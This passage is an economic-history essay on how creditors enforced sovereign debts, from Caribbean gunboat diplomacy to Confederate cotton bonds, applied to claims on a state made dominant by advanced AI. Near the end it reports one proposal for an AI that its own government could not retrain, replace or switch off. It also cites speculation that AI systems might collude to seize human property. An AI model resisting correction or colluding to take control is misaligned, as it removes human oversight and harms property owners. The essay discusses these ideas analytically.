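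Still, unlike a simple theory of coercion, Tunçer's argument explains why creditors needed the debtor state's cooperation. Foreign officials relied on local police, courts and soldiers to collect taxes. Creditors could pay for this cooperation, as they did in 1903 when they gave the Ottoman treasury a share of the proceeds. In Egypt, Britain took over the government instead, which was effective but cost far more than sitting on a commission.

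### Whether a rare threat could deter default

Sanctions followed only a minority of defaults, but the threat of sanctions can also prevent defaults, which then never appear in a list of them. Suppose that defaulting would save a government £2 million, and that losing control of its customs would be as bad as losing £5 million. If the chance of this supersanction is 28 per cent, the expected loss is £1.4 million, and default still looks worthwhile. If the chance is 60 per cent, perhaps because the country lies beside an important canal, the expected loss is £3 million, and the government will try to pay.

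Ahmed, Alfaro and Maurer (2010), in *Lawsuits and Empire*, examined whether the threat of American enforcement affected yields on Latin American bonds between 1904 and 1929. They reasoned that if investors believed the United States would enforce debts, spreads should fall when the policy began, even in countries where it had not yet acted. Spreads around the Caribbean did fall sharply and stayed low, including those of El Salvador, which did not agree to possible American customs control until 1921. Spreads for Brazil and Argentina, which were beyond Washington's reach, did not show the same pattern.

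Those two countries make a better comparison than Chile alone, because the study can compare borrowers inside the American sphere with neighbours outside it. The evidence from the end of the policy is weaker. Yields in the region rose after 1928, when the United States was withdrawing from debt enforcement, but American lending to foreign governments was also drying up.

Ahmed and colleagues then applied the test to modern lawsuits. In 1995 the investment fund Elliott Associates bought Panamanian debt with a face value of $28.75 million for about $17.5 million. It sued, a judge froze the proceeds from the sale of Panama's telephone company, and the fund eventually collected $71 million, including interest. Successful suits such as this between 1994 and 2007 had at most a small and brief effect on the yields of Latin American bonds, which suggests that winning a large sum from one government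 did little to persuade investors that others would pay.

The American threat was persuasive, but it did not make every debtor pay promptly. Costa Rica and Guatemala, both in default when Roosevelt announced his policy in 1904, held out until they faced direct threats in 1911 and 1913.

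## Claims on a state that no creditor can coerce, including a dominant AI power

Threats made Costa Rica and Guatemala settle with their bondholders before 1914, but nobody could have threatened the United States in the same way. Some researchers think advanced AI could give one country an even greater advantage over all the others. Their work, read alongside the history of debt collection, suggests an argument about foreigners with claims on such a country:

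1. Creditor governments collected debts by force only from weaker states.
2. Advanced AI might give one state, or a company it protects, overwhelming military and economic strength.
3. Foreigners who owned that state's bonds, held shares in its companies or relied on its promises of payment would then have no government able to enforce their claims.

Writers on AI have argued for the second step and for parts of the third, but the link to gunboat diplomacy is an inference. Creditors' inability to coerce the state would make their claims worthless only if debtors pay because someone can force them to.

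### Debtors too strong to coerce

Creditor governments have not always been able or willing to force a defaulting state to pay. Palmerston would not even forward a petition about Mississippi's debts, and Britain sent no fleet to Argentina after its default in 1890. Allied troops entered Russia after the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' loans in 1918, but they came mainly because of the war with Germany and left without collecting anything. When Britain and France stopped paying their war debts to the United States in the 1930s, Washington did little more than complain.

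But creditor governments seldom used force against weak states either, so most people who lost money in a default had no one to enforce their claims. All of a dominant state's foreign creditors would be in this position, which was already common.

Strong debtors also often paid. In *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, Weidenmier (2004) cites William English's finding that most American states repaid their debts of the 1830s and 1840s in full, although nobody could punish them for defaulting. Those that repaid went on to borrow more before the Civil War. States that repudiated their debts found it hard to borrow again. Mississippi, for example, repudiated $5 million of bonds in 1842 and another $2 million by popular vote ten years later.

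### The Confederacy's cotton bonds

Weidenmier's study concerns the Confederacy, the Southern states that fought the Union from 1861 to 1865. Its president, Jefferson Davis, had publicly defended Mississippi's default, and it stopped paying its domestic creditors on the terms it had promised. Investors had no reason to trust its reputation, so they must have had some other reason to lend. Weidenmier tests what economists call the gunboat model, in which states repay because creditors can punish them. Despite the model's name, the punishment need not involve ships, and in this case it was a refusal to supply weapons.

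By late 1862 the Confederacy owed £565,000 to Saul Isaac, Campbell and Company, a British firm that sold it rifles and uniforms. The firm restricted the Confederacy's credit, and arms shipments fell. In March 1863, largely to settle its debts to suppliers, the Confederacy issued £3 million of bonds through Erlanger, the Paris bank that sold Tunisia's first loan the same year. The Confederacy also tried to sell ordinary bonds in Amsterdam, where it bought few weapons.

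| | Cotton bonds, sold mainly in England | Amsterdam bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 7% | 8% |
| Issue price | 90 | 50 |
| Amount | £3 million face value | £2,500 raised |
| Security | Holder could exchange them for cotton | None |
| Payments | Made until March 1865 | None |

Erlanger kept 18 per cent of the cotton bonds' face value, which left the Confederacy with £2.16 million. Buying back some bonds to support the price, along with other costs, reduced this to about £1.5 million, less than 2 per cent of the Confederacy's spending on the war. Yet in September 1864 and March 1865, when its paper money was almost worthless, it paid £234,500 of interest and principal, partly by selling ships in Europe. Weidenmier concludes that it paid because it feared losing its British arms suppliers, and that such threats can support only a small amount of lending.

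The first conclusion is the stronger one. The Confederacy had also hoped the loan would help it win British recognition, but that hope was gone long before the last payments. The right to buy cotton at 6 pence a pound, when it sold for about 24 in Liverpool, helps explain why investors wanted the bonds, but not why a collapsing government kept paying interest in sterling. The small size of the loan is weaker evidence, because few people would lend much to a government that was likely to lose a war and disappear. The Confederacy also turned down an offer to issue £5 million because it did not think it could afford the payments.

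### Could AI make one state dominant?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most detailed economic case for the second step in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If machines did all the work, a country could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

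It illustrates the idea with this formula, in which Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Each economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country produces 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a bloc, produces 40 per cent. When the leader's output has grown fivefold, the bloc's output has roughly doubled, and the leader's share is 78 per cent. When the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, the bloc's has not quite tripled, and the leader's share is 98 per cent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the growth path.

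The leader must start with more than half of world output, or other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States now has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. No country can yet make advanced chips alone, so a leader that cut off trade would suffer at first, but it might recover quickly if it grew fast enough.

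The most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others is that they could copy its technology. Other countries could buy the leader's machines and take them apart, and American companies would want to sell AI services to the foreign factories that hold most of the world's equipment. Forethought thinks a leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology spreading. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong, one commenter replied that leaks would stop once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets. Even if that stopped spies, companies could still sell abroad.

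*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a model that tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, its use and computing hardware. The results were similarly divided, with the follower sometimes catching up and sometimes falling permanently behind across thousands of simulations with different assumptions. Followers did much better if they acted while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people keep control of it.

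A single company would find dominance harder to achieve. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, the rate Forethought first expected for the period soon after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion by then. In a later note in the essay, Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

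Economic dominance does not necessarily bring complete military dominance, since a much poorer country with nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion. But the poorer country could hardly use those weapons to collect a debt, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over unpaid interest.

### What else protects a claim

The third step matters more if ownership becomes the main source of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can replace all labour, nearly all income will go to whoever owns them. Poor countries could no longer catch up by putting cheap workers to better use. They also warn that a country that attracted enough capital might grow strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. Their warning is about tax havens, but it would presumably also apply to a country that stopped paying foreigners.

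A dominant AI power's need to borrow would be one of the first protections its creditors lost. A state that could finance everything from its own income would have no reason to please lenders, although it might need a lot of foreign money while still building data centres. Foreign investors would therefore have the most bargaining power before the state became dominant, when they could still refuse to invest.

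Suppliers would also lose their influence over a state that became self-sufficient. The Confederacy kept paying because it could not make enough rifles, and the United States still depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips.

A state's property abroad can also secure a claim against it. The law firm BCLP's note *International Law Recourse for Potential Expropriation of Foreign Assets by Russia* (2022) says investors who win arbitration cases against Russia may be able to collect from Russian state property in countries such as Britain and Switzerland. A dominant state could bring most of its property home first, or retaliate against a country whose courts seized it.

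Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tries to strengthen this protection. He proposes that investors worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, which would probably be in the United States. Some data centres would be in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States took foreigners' shares. Data centres in the United States could have remote switches that foreign governments controlled together. If nine countries each held a key, for example, the machines might run only while at least four kept sending approval, so any six could stop them. But a dominant state could remove the switches or build new data centres without them, so the switches would work best before the state became dominant.

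Two protections come from within the debtor state, and greater wealth would not remove them. One is that its own citizens hold the same securities as foreigners. Bostrom wants rich and powerful Americans to own AGI shares alongside foreigners, much as a multinational company takes on prominent local families as partners in a country with unreliable courts. This protects foreigners only if the government cannot easily separate the two groups. Germany separated them with stamped bonds between the wars, and electronic records would make it easier now. Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi (2015), in *How Taking from Foreigners Affects Domestic Human Rights*, note that it is unclear whether the classic case for protecting citizens' property also applies to foreigners' property.

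A creditor can also turn to the debtor's own courts, but they can protect it only as far as the government allows. In 1933 Congress cancelled the clauses in American government bonds that promised payment in gold, and the dollar soon lost 41 per cent of its value in gold. The Supreme Court ruled in *Perry v. United States* (1935) that Congress had no power to break this promise, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not proved a loss. Congress then closed the courts to such claims. An American president can also keep creditors away from money by decree, as Executive Order 14373 shows.

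Foreign shareholders may have more to fear than bondholders from a state that no creditor can coerce. Suppose a state owes foreign bondholders a sum equal to 25 per cent of its yearly output, and its output then grows a hundredfold. The debt is now only 0.25 per cent of output, so the state can easily afford to repay it. But a foreigner who owns 10 per cent of a company still owns 10 per cent after its profits have grown a hundredfold, so the state would gain far more by taking the shares. Bostrom likewise expects AGI companies to be a more tempting target than arms manufacturers, because they might make enormous profits while employing few people.

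### Foreign governments

A foreign government may want access to AI more than money. A 2026 Forethought newsletter advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain for access while the United States still needs their help against China. They could offer chips, sites for data centres, investment and diplomatic support, and threaten to supply China instead. But the United States would receive the chips first and could stop sharing its AI later. Chatham House, a London policy institute, similarly calls alignment with an AI superpower a bet that it will remain willing to provide access.

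The newsletter's fallback is for the United States to build its most powerful AI so that it refuses to help subdue other countries. This would bind a future government only if Americans could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI, so they would have to give up much of their own control. The newsletter admits that this might seem insane to them. The arrangement would protect other countries' independence but might not secure any payment.

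### Foreign shareholders

A foreign shareholder has rights under the host country's company law and benefits from whatever protects local shareholders, but a government can still reduce the value of those rights without singling out foreigners. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends a tax that the largest AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. Under Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, a public trust would own 50 per cent of the companies, a stake worth about $7 trillion. A company would have to double its number of shares to give the trust half, so an investor who owned 1 per cent would then own 0.5 per cent. American and foreign investors would lose the same proportion, but only Americans would share in the trust's benefits.

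Replying to comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom suggested an extra 10 per cent tax on incomes above $1 trillion, but said rates close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation. One commenter objected that founders and early investors did not deserve such a windfall after adding to the danger from AI. A government that wanted to take the shares could therefore give voters a moral reason as well as a financial one.

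### Citizens

American politicians and companies have also discussed giving citizens a claim on AI profits. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* reported that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would include people who own no shares. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* described talks among senior officials about government stakes in AI companies, which had produced no decision by June 2026. Citizens rely on elections and the courts to enforce such promises, and never relied on a foreign navy, so they lose nothing when foreign enforcement disappears. However, a later government could change the law.

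But their political power might weaken if the state no longer needed their work or taxes. A comment on *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely kept their political power, and gives the European aristocracy as an example. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that people who can no longer stop production may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that the ability to use violence would pass to machines too, and that payments to people without any leverage would be charity.

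Mowshowitz also doubts that human property would survive, since AI systems might come to own most capital and then agree among themselves to take the rest. *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that today's AI shares will entitle their owners to a fortune afterwards, and considers human extinction a less strange outcome. In *48* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Guive Assadi argues instead that AI systems which owned property would leave humans' property alone, because seizing it could damage the capital markets they used. That is a reason to respect property in general, but it protects a particular group only if that group's losses would make other owners fear for their own property. Governments have often taken foreigners' property without alarming their own citizens.
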